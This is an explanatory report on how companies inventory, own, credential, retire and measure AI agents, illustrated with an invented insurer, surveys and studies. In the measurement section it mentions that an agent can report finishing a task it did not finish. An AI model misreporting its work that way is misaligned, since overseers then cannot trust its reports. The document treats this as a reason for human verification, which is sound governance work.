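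The estimate helps the insurer decide how much more searching is worthwhile. The insurer guessed earlier that nine in ten agents only reword text or tidy notes. If that also held for the 90 unseen agents, only nine would need an entry. But agents that both searches missed may differ from the rest, so relying on that figure would be unwise.

### What surveys say about company inventories

No survey in this field seems to have tried such an estimate. Researchers ask managers what they know or believe they know, and the best-known results come from organisations with a commercial interest.

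The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these respondents, 68% claimed high visibility of their agents and autonomous workflows, but 82% had discovered at least one that security or IT did not know about. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, financed the project and helped write the questionnaire. IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026) asked executives about AI in general. The study, published with the Dubai Future Foundation, a government-backed body, recommends "orchestration" platforms, a kind of software that IBM sells. Gartner (2025), the oldest of the three surveys, asked managers of business applications how they govern agents.

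| Survey | When | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals, organisations of various sizes | Claim to have high visibility of agents and autonomous workflows | 68% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | January 2026 | The same people | Discovery in the past year of an agent or workflow that security or IT did not know about | 82% |
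| IBM Institute for Business Value | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 1,006 senior executives responsible for AI strategy, delivery or governance | A complete, or current, AI inventory | 18% |
| Gartner | May and June 2025 | 360 IT application leaders, organisations with at least 250 full-time staff | Strong agreement that the right governance structures are in place for agents | 13% |

At least half of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents must have given both answers, since 68% and 82% add up to 150%. The Alliance reads this as misplaced confidence, and for some companies it surely is. But a company can give both answers honestly. A manager at the invented insurer, which knows about 70% of its agents, might well call that high visibility and still come across unknown agents every month. A company that searches hard will also find more unknown agents than one that never looks, so the 82% partly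 reflects how hard companies searched. Half of those who had found an unknown agent said it had happened more than once.

The organisations have also made their results sound stronger when describing them. The Alliance's press release is headed "82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments", but the respondents had reported agents they had already discovered, which were therefore no longer unknown. The Alliance reports agents that security or IT "did not previously know about", while Token Security, the sponsor, uses the stronger phrase "created entirely without the knowledge".

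The description of IBM's 18% has changed in a similar way. *AI in motion* calls the inventory "complete" in its summary and "current" in its main text, and does not print the survey question. A list can be up to date for the systems on it and still omit many others. IBM's article on agent sprawl describes the figure as the share of organisations with a current and complete inventory "of their AI agents", although the study also covers models, assistants and workflows. The study also found that 27% knew where their AI was in use, so some companies evidently know roughly where to look without having a full list.

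Gartner's 13% counts only people who "strongly agreed". The release does not give the share who somewhat agreed, which may be large. In the same survey, 12% strongly agreed and 34% somewhat agreed that agents would replace applications within two to four years. By April 2026 Gartner was reporting that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance, without giving a date or sample. This appears to be the same result, which was almost a year old by then.

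These percentages measure different things, so averaging them makes no sense. One concerns what respondents believe, another whether an event happened, another whether a document exists, and another how many people hold a strong opinion. The respondents were different kinds of people, surveyed in different years, and some figures cover only agents while others cover all AI. None of the organisations says it chose respondents at random, so the usual margin of error, about five points for 418 people, would understate the uncertainty.

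Small changes in a survey question can affect the results more than differences between the companies. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity-software firm Strata, 21% said they kept a real-time registry of agents and a further 32% kept records that were not real-time. Together, 53% had some kind of list, nearly three times IBM's 18%. Only 8% had no registry and no stated plan for one. A company that updates a spreadsheet each quarter could be counted as having a list in one survey but not in the other.

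Counts of agents differ even more. *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026), an IBM Institute for Business Value survey of 2,000 technology executives, reports that companies expect to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, an increase of 38%. That implies about 1,200 today, a hundred times the average of 12 in the Salesforce report. IBM's respondents work for organisations with about 33,500 staff on average, and IBM counts any AI-enabled system that can carry out multi-step actions with limited human intervention. IBM's own figures are also hard to reconcile, because it reports expected growth of 38% overall but 60% to 87% across regions. It may have calculated the two differently, but it does not explain the gap.

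The surveys indicate only that many companies have found agents they did not know about and that complete inventories are uncommon. The insurer cannot work out from them how many agents it has missed, and its own two lists are a better guide to that.

### Banning unapproved tools or offering approved ones

Some of what the insurer finds will be shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use for work without the company's approval or knowledge. Typically, an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a free chatbot to draft a reply. The insurer has no contract limiting what the supplier can do with the text, and no record that anyone sent it. The insurer can block such tools, offer an approved one, or both.

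The case for blocking a tool is that it is quick and cheap, and stops people who were using the tool only because it was convenient. The main objection is that others will keep using it without the company's knowledge. Max Goss, an analyst at Gartner, argues that staff who cannot do their work in approved tools will probably go around the company's controls and use shadow AI, which carries "far greater risks". IBM's article repeats this argument and credits it to Gartner, so it does not add a second opinion. Gartner supplies no data on what staff did after a ban.

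The closest figure comes from IBM's survey of technology executives. More than two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said that business units bypass IT to adopt AI. This suggests that bypassing is common, but it reflects only the views of the executives being bypassed. The figure also does not separate companies that ban AI tools from companies that offer them, so it cannot show that bans make bypassing worse. Staff may bypass IT because approval takes months, or because nobody has told them that they need it.

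Whether a ban reduces risk depends on how many staff switch to hidden use and how much riskier that use is. Suppose that 400 of the insurer's staff use a public chatbot and the insurer blocks it. If 300 stop and 100 switch to their phones, the ban increases total risk only if each hidden user is more than four times as risky as before. That is possible, because private phones have no company filter or log, and staff may not be in the habit of removing customers' names when using them. But nobody has measured the difference in risk, and if only ten people switched to their phones, the ban would be easy to defend.

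The insurer could not tell from its network logs whether staff had given up the chatbot or moved to their phones, because visits to the blocked site from company devices would fall to zero either way. Its capture-recapture estimate would also become less reliable, because more of the AI in use would not appear in any log. The insurer would learn more from an anonymous questionnaire given before and after the block. Better still, it could give an approved tool to a randomly chosen half of its branches before the others and compare what staff in the two groups report.

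Approved tools can be both useful to staff and visible to the company. The insurer gets a contract, an administrator's list and a place to set rules about which data an agent can reach. Chris Pesola, chief information officer of the engineering company Roush, says in a press release from IBM (2026) that his goal is to make shadow IT visible, not to eliminate it, so that teams can get help without slowing down. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise advises companies not to shut down experiments, and to record each agent's purpose and owner and review its permissions when it is created. A form that opens when someone saves a new agent will catch far more agents than a yearly request by email.

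Approving an official tool increases total use, because it attracts people who would never have opened the public one, and staff with an easy way to build agents will build many. The insurer would also have to pay for licences, which at an invented price of $25 per user a month would cost $270,000 a year for 900 users. The specialists disagree about how many tools to approve. In its article, IBM advises companies to limit the number of platforms on which staff build agents, while Gartner, in its 2025 release, considers it too early to depend on a single vendor. Each extra platform gives the insurer another list to export and match, which is a reason to add one only when staff need something the existing platforms cannot do.

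For the insurer, a narrow ban and a good approved tool seem the best choice on present evidence. It could block outside agents that ask for ongoing access to mailboxes or customer files, where one mistake can expose thousands of people, and offer an approved chatbot for letters and notes. The chatbot should be ready on the day the block begins, because staff who have to wait six months for a replacement will find their own in the meantime.

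## Giving each system an owner, an identity and an end date

The insurer's merged list now contains 210 agents, along with its bots, models and embedded features. Most entries give the agent's name, its maker and the search that found it. That is enough to count the agents, but suppose a broker calls on a Friday evening because one of them has sent her a stranger's policy details. The person on duty finds the entry "BrokerQuote_v2 (copy)" but still doesn't know whom to call, what else the agent can access or how to stop it.

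### A complete record for the broker agent

The assistant who built the agent now works in another department, so the insurer makes the head of broker service the agent's owner. An owner is the named person who answers for a system's purpose, behaviour and retirement. To prevent a repeat of the cover that nobody ordered, the new owner has an administrator change the agent's settings so that an employee must approve every policy change. She then fills in the record.

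| Field | Entry for the broker agent | Later decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers brokers' questions about the price of changing a home or motor policy | Whether a proposed new use needs a new approval |
| Owner | Head of broker service; her deputy when she is away | Who decides on changes, and whom to call at night |
| Approved operators | Four named staff may edit or restart it; brokers may only send questions | Whose access to remove when somebody changes jobs |
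| Model and version | Supplier's language model, September 2026 version; instructions, version 14 | Whether the last test still applies |
| Tools | Look up a policy, price a change, send a reply, change a policy | What to test, and what damage to look for after a fault |
| Data reached | Names, addresses, driving and claims history; no medical reports | Whom to notify after a leak |
| Degree of autonomy | Replies to brokers alone; changes a policy only after an employee approves | How closely people need to check its work |
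| Account | Its own login, which no person uses | Which login to disable, and which log entries to read |
| Last test | 12 October 2026: 60 past questions, 58 correct replies, no unapproved changes | Whether it may stay in use |
| Review date | 12 April 2027; the login expires that day unless the owner renews it | Whether to keep, change or retire it |
| Shutdown procedure | Disable the login, pause the agent, send brokers' messages to the team mailbox, put two staff on replies | How to stop it without stopping the work |

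The claims bot and the pricing model use the same form, except that it lists the version of the script or statistical model instead of the language model. The summary button needs only a short entry with its purpose, its owner, the data it reads and the setting that switches it off.

The owner is probably the hardest field to fill well. The assistant knows best how the agent works, but she doesn't have the authority to make brokers wait until Monday for their quotes, and the agent's faults no longer affect her job. Microsoft's identity software splits the role between a technical "owner", who handles set-up and credentials, and a "sponsor" from the business, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor. The owner in the insurer's record is what Microsoft calls a sponsor.

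### Agent cards and dependency graphs

AI governance practitioners want much the same record. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and other specialists at companies that are expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Almost all the interviewees agreed that a company first needs an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

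They also asked for an agent card, a standard summary of each agent, like a nutrition label. Its fields overlap heavily with the insurer's table, but it adds evidence of least privilege, meaning proof that the agent can reach only the data and tools its task requires. In the insurer's record, "no medical reports" is only a typed entry. An administrator could attach an export of the account's actual permissions so that a reviewer could check the entry against it.

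A dependency graph shows which systems use which others. At the insurer, the claims bot writes the claims records, the actuaries refit the pricing model to those records each year, the broker agent calls the pricing model, and brokers pass its quotes to clients. If the bot types dates into the wrong box in March, the error could reach a client's quote the following year, three steps away. Nobody looking at the bot's own record would see this. One interviewee wanted to see such second- and third-degree connections on screen and click through to each agent.

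The graph also helps when the insurer wants to switch something off, because other systems may depend on it. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a public registry of agents, cites left-pad, a trivial piece of shared code whose removal from a software library disrupted thousands of projects. Similarly, an old pricing model that the actuarial team no longer uses may still supply the broker agent.

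The evidence for all this is weaker than the survey of 370 suggests. The near-unanimous call for an inventory comes from the ten interviews. In the published survey results, which cover other topics, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way. Elsayed and Jones don't explain how they found their interviewees, and they thank Credo AI's own governance experts for their insights, so some of the ten may have been colleagues. Their study is reasonable evidence of what specialists ask for, but it didn't measure whether companies with cards and graphs have fewer failures.

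### How a program gets its own login

The broker agent needs a login because the policy software rejects requests that don't come from a valid account. At first the agent used the assistant's login. The alternative is a machine identity, an account or credential that belongs to a program rather than a person. Setting one up typically takes five steps.

1. An administrator creates an account for this agent alone and enters it in the agent's record.
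2. The administrator grants the account the permissions it needs and no others. The broker agent may read home and motor policies, request a price, submit a policy change for approval and send mail from one address.
3. When the agent starts, its software proves to the identity system that it is entitled to the account, for example with a secret key. The identity system returns a token, a digital pass that expires after perhaps an hour.
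4. The software attaches the token to each request. The policy software checks the account's permissions, then carries out or refuses the request and logs it under the agent's name.
5. When the insurer retires the agent, the administrator disables the account. The agent can't obtain another token, and the last one stops working within the hour.

Some companies skip the token and give the agent a permanent key or a password, which works for anyone who finds it in an old script until somebody changes it. In the Strata-commissioned survey of 285 respondents, 44% said they used or planned to use permanent keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames with passwords (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), hosted by the access-software vendor Aembit, found that a third of organisations were unsure how often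 they changed their agents' credentials, and a further 9% changed them rarely or never.

A separate login is no protection if the administrator grants too many permissions. In the same report, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Granting broad access takes a minute, while working out exactly which permissions the broker agent needs might take an afternoon.

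Agent identities have no settled standard yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft project on the subject for NIST, the US standards agency. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST is still collecting comments on the project.

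### How access passes from one colleague to another

Some of the insurer's motor claims involve injuries, and the claims software lets only the injury team open medical reports. A claims handler on that team builds an agent that summarises claim files. She connects it to the claims software with her own login and shares it with the complaints department, which also has to read long files.

A colleague in complaints asks the agent to summarise a file. The agent opens everything in the file under the login of the handler who made it, including a medical report, and replies with a paragraph that mentions the client's depression. The colleague has no permission to read medical reports. She didn't steal a password, and the claims software worked correctly, since the request came from an account with the right permission. The log records that the handler opened the report. This problem is called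 permission inheritance, because everyone who can use the agent gets some of its maker's access.

A governance professional in healthcare described the same problem to Elsayed and Jones. They add that a second agent can obtain the data by requesting it from the first, so the leak doesn't have to involve a person. An attacker who takes over the agent also gains access to everything the maker could reach.

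Microsoft warns of this in the documentation for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents without code. By default, a maker can attach personal credentials to an agent's tools. An administrator can instead require each user's own credentials, in which case the colleague in complaints would get a summary without the medical report, or an error message. The change applies at once to every agent in that part of the system, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in. Copilot Studio also shows makers a warning before they publish an agent that uses their credentials. A check that would stop them from sharing such an agent was still in development in July, according to Microsoft (2026).

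The insurer therefore has three choices for each agent.

| | Maker's login | Each user's login | Agent's own login |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Whatever its maker can | Whatever the person asking can | What an administrator has granted |
| Whose name the logs show | The maker's | The user's | The agent's |
| Can it run with nobody signed in? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What happens when the maker leaves | It fails once IT closes her account | It keeps working | It keeps working |

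The claims summaries should use each user's login, because the people who ask for them are employees with their own permissions. The broker agent needs its own login because it has to answer at 9 p.m., when no employee is signed in. Its account can read every home and motor policy, but each broker should see only her own clients, so the lookup tool must check which broker is asking and return only her clients' policies. Telling the language model to keep clients apart would be weaker protection, since the model may not follow the instruction every time.

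Running an agent under its maker's login has few advantages besides speed, and it mixes the agent's work with the maker's in the logs. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agents' activity from people's.

### From registration to retirement

The company should have registered the broker agent before it answered its first broker. Registration is also the easiest time to ask whether the company needs the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six government agencies from five countries, advises organisations to consider cutting low-value processes, since that may carry less risk than giving them to an agent. If most brokers ask the same three questions, for example, a page of prices might be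 enough.

The insurer then tests the agent on real past questions, after which the agent needs approval from its owner and from somebody who did not build it. Each approval covers one version. If the supplier replaces the language model in December, the October test results are for an agent that the insurer no longer runs, and the same is true if an operator adds a tool or rewrites the instructions. The prototype by Pautsch and colleagues ties each piece of test evidence to a single version. A separate log of approvals and withdrawals accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. For a small change, such as a corrected telephone number, the insurer could rerun a short test and skip the second approval.

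Retiring an agent requires several steps besides deleting it from its platform. The owner checks the dependency graph and warns anyone who still relies on the agent. An administrator disables its login, cancels any keys and removes the operators' access. The insurer keeps the record and the logs in case of later complaints.

### A registry that blocks untested agents

All these steps depend on people remembering them, but a registry can enforce some of them. A registry is software that holds the inventory and can also control whether a system may run. The one Kang and Wang built on Amazon's cloud platform doesn't let an agent advance without test evidence (*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, 2026).

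Every agent in the registry starts as a draft. To become "approved", it has to score at least 0.90 out of 1 for both correctness and tool use, and pass limits on faithfulness, helpfulness, speed and harm. To become "published", it has to keep passing over several rounds, and a person has to sign off on it. When one agent searches the registry for another to do a task, the search returns only published agents. If a published agent's scores fall, or a newer version passes, the registry marks the agent "deprecated" and retires it after a grace period. An agent that has gone more than seven days without a test gets one automatically.

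Kang and Wang tried this with six agents that answered questions about staff records and employment rules, using made-up data. Each agent got five questions in the first round. Four agents reached "published". The other two stayed at "approved" because the language model they shared scored 0.22 for helpfulness in longer conversations, below the minimum of 0.70. Blocking those two was the most realistic test of the registry. No agent went a week without a test, so Kang and Wang backdated some test dates to check that the registry would detect the gap. They described the demotion of a published agent only as a hypothetical case.

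The registry exists to prevent the promotion of agents that miss the required scores. Yet one agent scored 0.80 for correctness in the first round, below the required 0.90, and the results still list it as having passed. Kang and Wang say that it passed the minimum gates "with lowest margins" and don't explain the discrepancy.

Five questions are also a weak test of an agent. An agent that gets a fifth of its answers wrong still has about a 33% chance of answering all five correctly (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). To be 95% confident that an agent errs less than 10% of the time, the insurer would need to see it answer 29 typical questions in a row without an error. Kang and Wang call the trial a validation of the architecture, not statistically significant evidence. The trial shows that someone can connect test scores to an agent's status on a commercial platform, but not that the tests pick out the right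 agents or that the method works for hundreds of them.

Longer tests would be affordable. Kang and Wang put the cost at $2.10 per agent a month for four rounds of five questions. At the same rate, four rounds of 30 questions would cost $12.60, or $1,260 a month for 100 agents. Writing good questions and settling the correct answers would also take staff time, which would probably cost more than the tests themselves.

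A gate like this stops only agents that need something from the registry. It would not have stopped the claims handler's agent from spreading through the complaints department, because she shared it by hand and it ran on her login. The insurer could close most of this gap by requiring a registry entry for every machine account and banning the sharing of agents that use their maker's login.

### How the records go wrong

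Agents lose their owners when staff leave or change jobs. If 15% of the insurer's staff do so each year, and its roughly 300 agents are spread evenly among them, about 45 agents lose their owner every year. Nobody seems to have measured the real rate. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) assumed 5% a month in a simulation of invented hospital groups. At that rate, nearly half of all agents would have no owner after a year.

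When an agent's sponsor leaves the company, Microsoft's identity software automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. The software notifies the manager and any co-sponsors only if the company has set up those messages, according to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*. The agent therefore always has a listed sponsor, but that person may be a manager who has never heard of it. The insurer could give each new owner 30 days to confirm that she wants the agent, and could pause the agent if she doesn't answer. Pausing will sometimes interrupt an agent that people need, which is a good reason to have a shutdown procedure on file.

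**Staff can keep their access after a system is retired.** The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, had retired 24 of its bots by December 2022. GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) found that 55 of the 56 staff assigned to run those bots kept their access for longer than 14 days, the limit the auditors took from GSA's policy. Seven people kept access for almost ten months to a retired bot that had handled personal data such as social security numbers. GSA never removed the 13 developers' access. The programme's director said that nobody had considered how to retire bots when the programme began. GSA replied that it reduces the risk by disabling retired bots promptly, but agreed that it should improve.

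This programme had official policies and a known list of 143 active and retired bots, so companies with thousands of staff-built agents may well do worse. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 21% of respondents to the survey Token Security paid for had a formal process for retiring agents. Prakash and colleagues propose giving every agent an expiry date, after which its credentials stop working automatically. Their simulation can't show that this helps, because they chose both how often things would go wrong and how often each kind of oversight would catch it. The idea still has a clear advantage, because if everyone forgets about the broker agent, it loses its login on 12 April instead of keeping it indefinitely.

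**Records go out of date.** The same GSA auditors read the security plans for 16 systems that bots used. Staff had not updated any of them as the agency's policy required, and seven didn't mention bots. When the auditors pointed this out, the agency made the updates optional, but it later promised to restore the requirement.

People are unlikely to keep eleven fields current for hundreds of agents. Elsayed and Jones suggest filling in agent cards automatically from the platforms where the agents run. For the broker agent, that could cover the model version, tools, permissions and last test. A person still has to supply the agent's purpose, owner and shutdown procedure, but it is reasonable to ask a busy manager to update three fields twice a year.

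**Many companies keep records of their agents in more than one place.** In the Strata-funded survey reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 60% said they use a custom or standalone database, 42% an identity provider, 34% an internal service registry and 17% an outside agent platform. These figures add up to 153%, so many companies must have chosen more than one.

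Suppose the insurer's inventory lists the broker agent as "in use" and names the assistant as its owner. The platform's list shows that somebody deleted the agent in June, but the identity system still has an active login for it. Deciding which source is authoritative for each field is simpler than merging all three into a new database, which would be a fourth list to maintain. The identity system would be authoritative for permissions, the platform for tools and versions, and the inventory for purpose and owner. The insurer can then compare the sources weekly and assign each mismatch to a named person. An active login for a deleted agent is the most urgent mismatch, and an administrator can disable it the same day.

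## Measuring use, performance and cost

On 12 April 2027 the head of broker service has to decide whether to renew the broker agent's login. The agent's record includes its purpose and last test result, but not how many brokers use it, how often it is right in daily work or what each reply costs. She needs to measure these in the agent's normal work, and there is no agreed way to do so.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, has tried to find out how companies and researchers currently monitor deployed AI. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. (They report a total of "over 250" participants, but their counts for the three workshops add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the workshop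 notes and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The paper lists problems but doesn't test any methods. It focuses on generative AI, but the categories also suit the insurer's bots and models.

| Category | Question | What the insurer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still do its job? | Share of the broker agent's replies that give the right price |
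| Operational | Is the service steady? | Hours when the claims bot stood idle; cost of each run |
| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | How often call-centre staff open the full file after reading a summary |
| Security | Can somebody attack or misuse it? | Attempts by brokers to look up other brokers' clients |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and company rules? | Share of policy changes with a recorded approval |
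| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect people more widely? | Price increases by age group and district |

The insurer does not need all six rows for every system. The summary button's short entry justifies occasionally checking its summaries, while the pricing model needs at least the first, fifth and sixth rows.

One workshop participant asked whether anybody had established a performance baseline, which is easy to forget. Suppose an insurer's clerks used to enter 2% of claims wrongly. If nobody recorded that rate, the insurer can't tell whether a bot that gets 1% wrong is an improvement. It should measure the old process before it launches the bot, because afterwards the clerks will have moved to other work.

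### Systems, use, work and value

Rao and colleagues leave out adoption, which is usually the first thing that companies report. The insurer has an estimated 299 agents. Suppose that 140 of them ran last month, that they finished 20,000 tasks, and that this saved staff 500 hours after the time spent on checks and repairs. These are four separate quantities: systems that exist, systems in use, work completed and value gained. A high figure for one doesn't guarantee a high figure for the next. An agent that emails a nightly report to 40 managers is in use, and it completes its task every night, but it has no value if nobody opens the email. (A monthly count of use can also miss a valuable agent, such as one that prepares renewal letters once a year.)

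Companies confused these quantities before they had agents. Gina Schaefer of the consultancy Deloitte wrote in *Scaling robotic process automation (RPA)* (2018) that many organisations looked only at their "bot count". She advised them to also track financial returns, staff time saved, transaction volumes, utilisation and maintenance. Her post gives no figures, and Deloitte sold such advice, but DaVita's figure of 10,000 agents is the same kind of count.

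The best evidence on the gap between work and value comes from software development, where the tools record each stage of production. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double developers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are batches of code changes that a developer submits for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

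That doubling includes everything else that changed at the company in the meantime. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, but crediting AI with the whole doubling would almost certainly overstate it.

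Cost rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main tool, Claude Code, went from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Some of this increase probably reflects a move from another tool, Cursor, whose cost is not included. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the effect on reviewers. Each had about twice as many to review, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

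A target can also encourage people to produce more units without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. But they write that their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

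Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, came closer to measuring value by following output through to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, or saved batches of changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, or versions ready for users, rose by only 30%.

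More apps also appeared in three of the four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps people still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. The doubled load on reviewers in the other study fits this explanation. Demirer and colleagues' data exclude software that companies write for internal use, so the 30% may not apply to a company like the insurer. But a company that measured only commits could report a gain six times as large as its gain in releases.

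### Measures for each kind of system

For a bot, the basic measures are the completion rate, the exception rate and the repair rate. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claim forms in a week. The claims bot enters 930, passes 50 to a clerk because the policy number is missing, and stops partway through the other 20. Its completion rate is 93% and its exception rate is 5%. The repair rate is how often a developer has to fix the bot, say three times a month, taking 12 hours in total.

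The insurer should calculate the rate from the number of forms it received rather than the number the bot opened. If the bot loses its connection to the mailbox for a day, it never opens that day's forms, and a rate based on opened forms would stay at 93%. A rise in exceptions can be an early sign that somebody has redesigned the form. A bot that types dates into the wrong box still completes every form, so a clerk also has to compare some entries with the original emails.

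The basic measure of a model's performance is the ratio of actual outcomes to its estimates. For the pricing model, this is $480 ÷ $400, or 1.2. The insurer should also calculate the ratio for separate groups of customers. If the model estimated $100 too little for young drivers and $100 too much for an equal number of older ones, the overall average would be right, but both groups would pay the wrong price.

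Staff can check the summary button by comparing a few dozen summaries with the full files and counting how many leave out an open complaint. This count is more useful than the number of clicks, which mostly depends on how many calls came in.

Agents are the hardest to measure, because an agent can report that it finished a task when it did not. Suppose the broker agent receives 1,000 requests in a month, answers 900 and passes 100 to staff. The platform would show a success rate of 90%. An employee checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds that 90 are right. That suggests about 810 of the 900 answers were right, so the verified success rate is 81% of all requests. With a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be from about 74% to 85%.

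The human intervention rate is the share of requests in which a person has to take over or correct the agent. The insurer's rate is at least 10%, because the agent passed that share of requests to employees. The rate excludes routine approvals of policy changes but includes each change that an employee alters or rejects. A falling rate is a good sign only if the verified success rate does not also fall, since employees may have stopped checking the agent's work closely.

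The cost per completed task should include failures and staff time as well as the bill for the language model. Rao and colleagues list hidden labour among the costs that companies fail to track. For example, a system might give 900 answers in a month, 810 of them correct. If the model and platform cost $500, that is about 56 cents per answer. If staff also spend 60 hours on approvals, checks and corrections at $40 an hour, that adds $2,400. The total is then $2,900, or $3.58 per correct answer.

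If an employee would take eight minutes to answer the same question, at a cost of $5.33, the agent saves $1.75 per correct answer, or about $1,400 a month. If the employee would take only five minutes, at $3.33, the agent costs more than it saves. The head of broker service needs to know how long her staff took before they had the agent, and she should allow for the cost of any wrong price that the insurer has to honour.

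### Measuring drift with the stability index

An insurer can check for changes in its pricing model's inputs long before the claims arrive. The most widely used measure in credit scoring is the population stability index, which compares today's mix of customers with the mix when the company built the model. For each group of customers, an analyst calculates (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected), where actual is the group's share of customers today, expected is its original share, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is the sum of these results.

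| Drivers' age | Expected share | Actual share | Actual − expected | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and over | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 30 to 49 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

The product is never negative, because when a group's share falls, both the difference and the logarithm are negative. Increases and decreases therefore can't cancel out. The same ten-point change also counts more in a small group than in a large one.

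By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) credit these thresholds to Lewis, who wrote a textbook on credit scoring, and say that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically. By this standard, the insurer would take no action at 0.063, even though the share of drivers under 30 has grown by half.

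The thresholds also stay the same however many customers and groups the analyst compares. Even if nothing has changed, the new customers will differ slightly from the original ones by chance, and the index will average roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of new customers. With ten groups and 50 new customers, that is 0.18, well into the "small change" range.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran a test on data with no drift. He drew daily batches from a fixed set of about 30,000 personal records, sorted them into ten groups and set the alarm threshold at 0.2. With 50 records a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 200 it went off on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 it never went off. The paper is a preprint that uses a single dataset, and parts of it are unreliable. For example, Singh writes that a stricter setting sharply reduced false alarms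 from other methods, but his detailed results show no difference. The finding about small batches is still what one would expect from the arithmetic.

A better threshold depends on the number of cases. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) builds on earlier work that derives one from the chi-square distribution, which describes how much such an index varies by chance. With three groups, the limit is 5.99 divided by the number of new customers, and chance alone pushes the index above it only 5% of the time. For 50 customers the limit is 0.12, so the insurer's 0.063 could easily be chance. For 1,000 customers it is 0.006, so the change is almost certainly real. The paper also gives a rule for how many cases a company needs to detect a change of a given size.

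Large companies have the opposite problem, since with enough customers even a trivial change is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male clients moves from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 clients, this change is significant on a standard test, though few bankers would consider it important. They suggest also calculating the overlap between the old and new customer mixes, which a manager can understand without knowing statistics. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two shares for each group. For the insurer's drivers that is 40 + 30 + 20, so 90% of the mix is the same as before.

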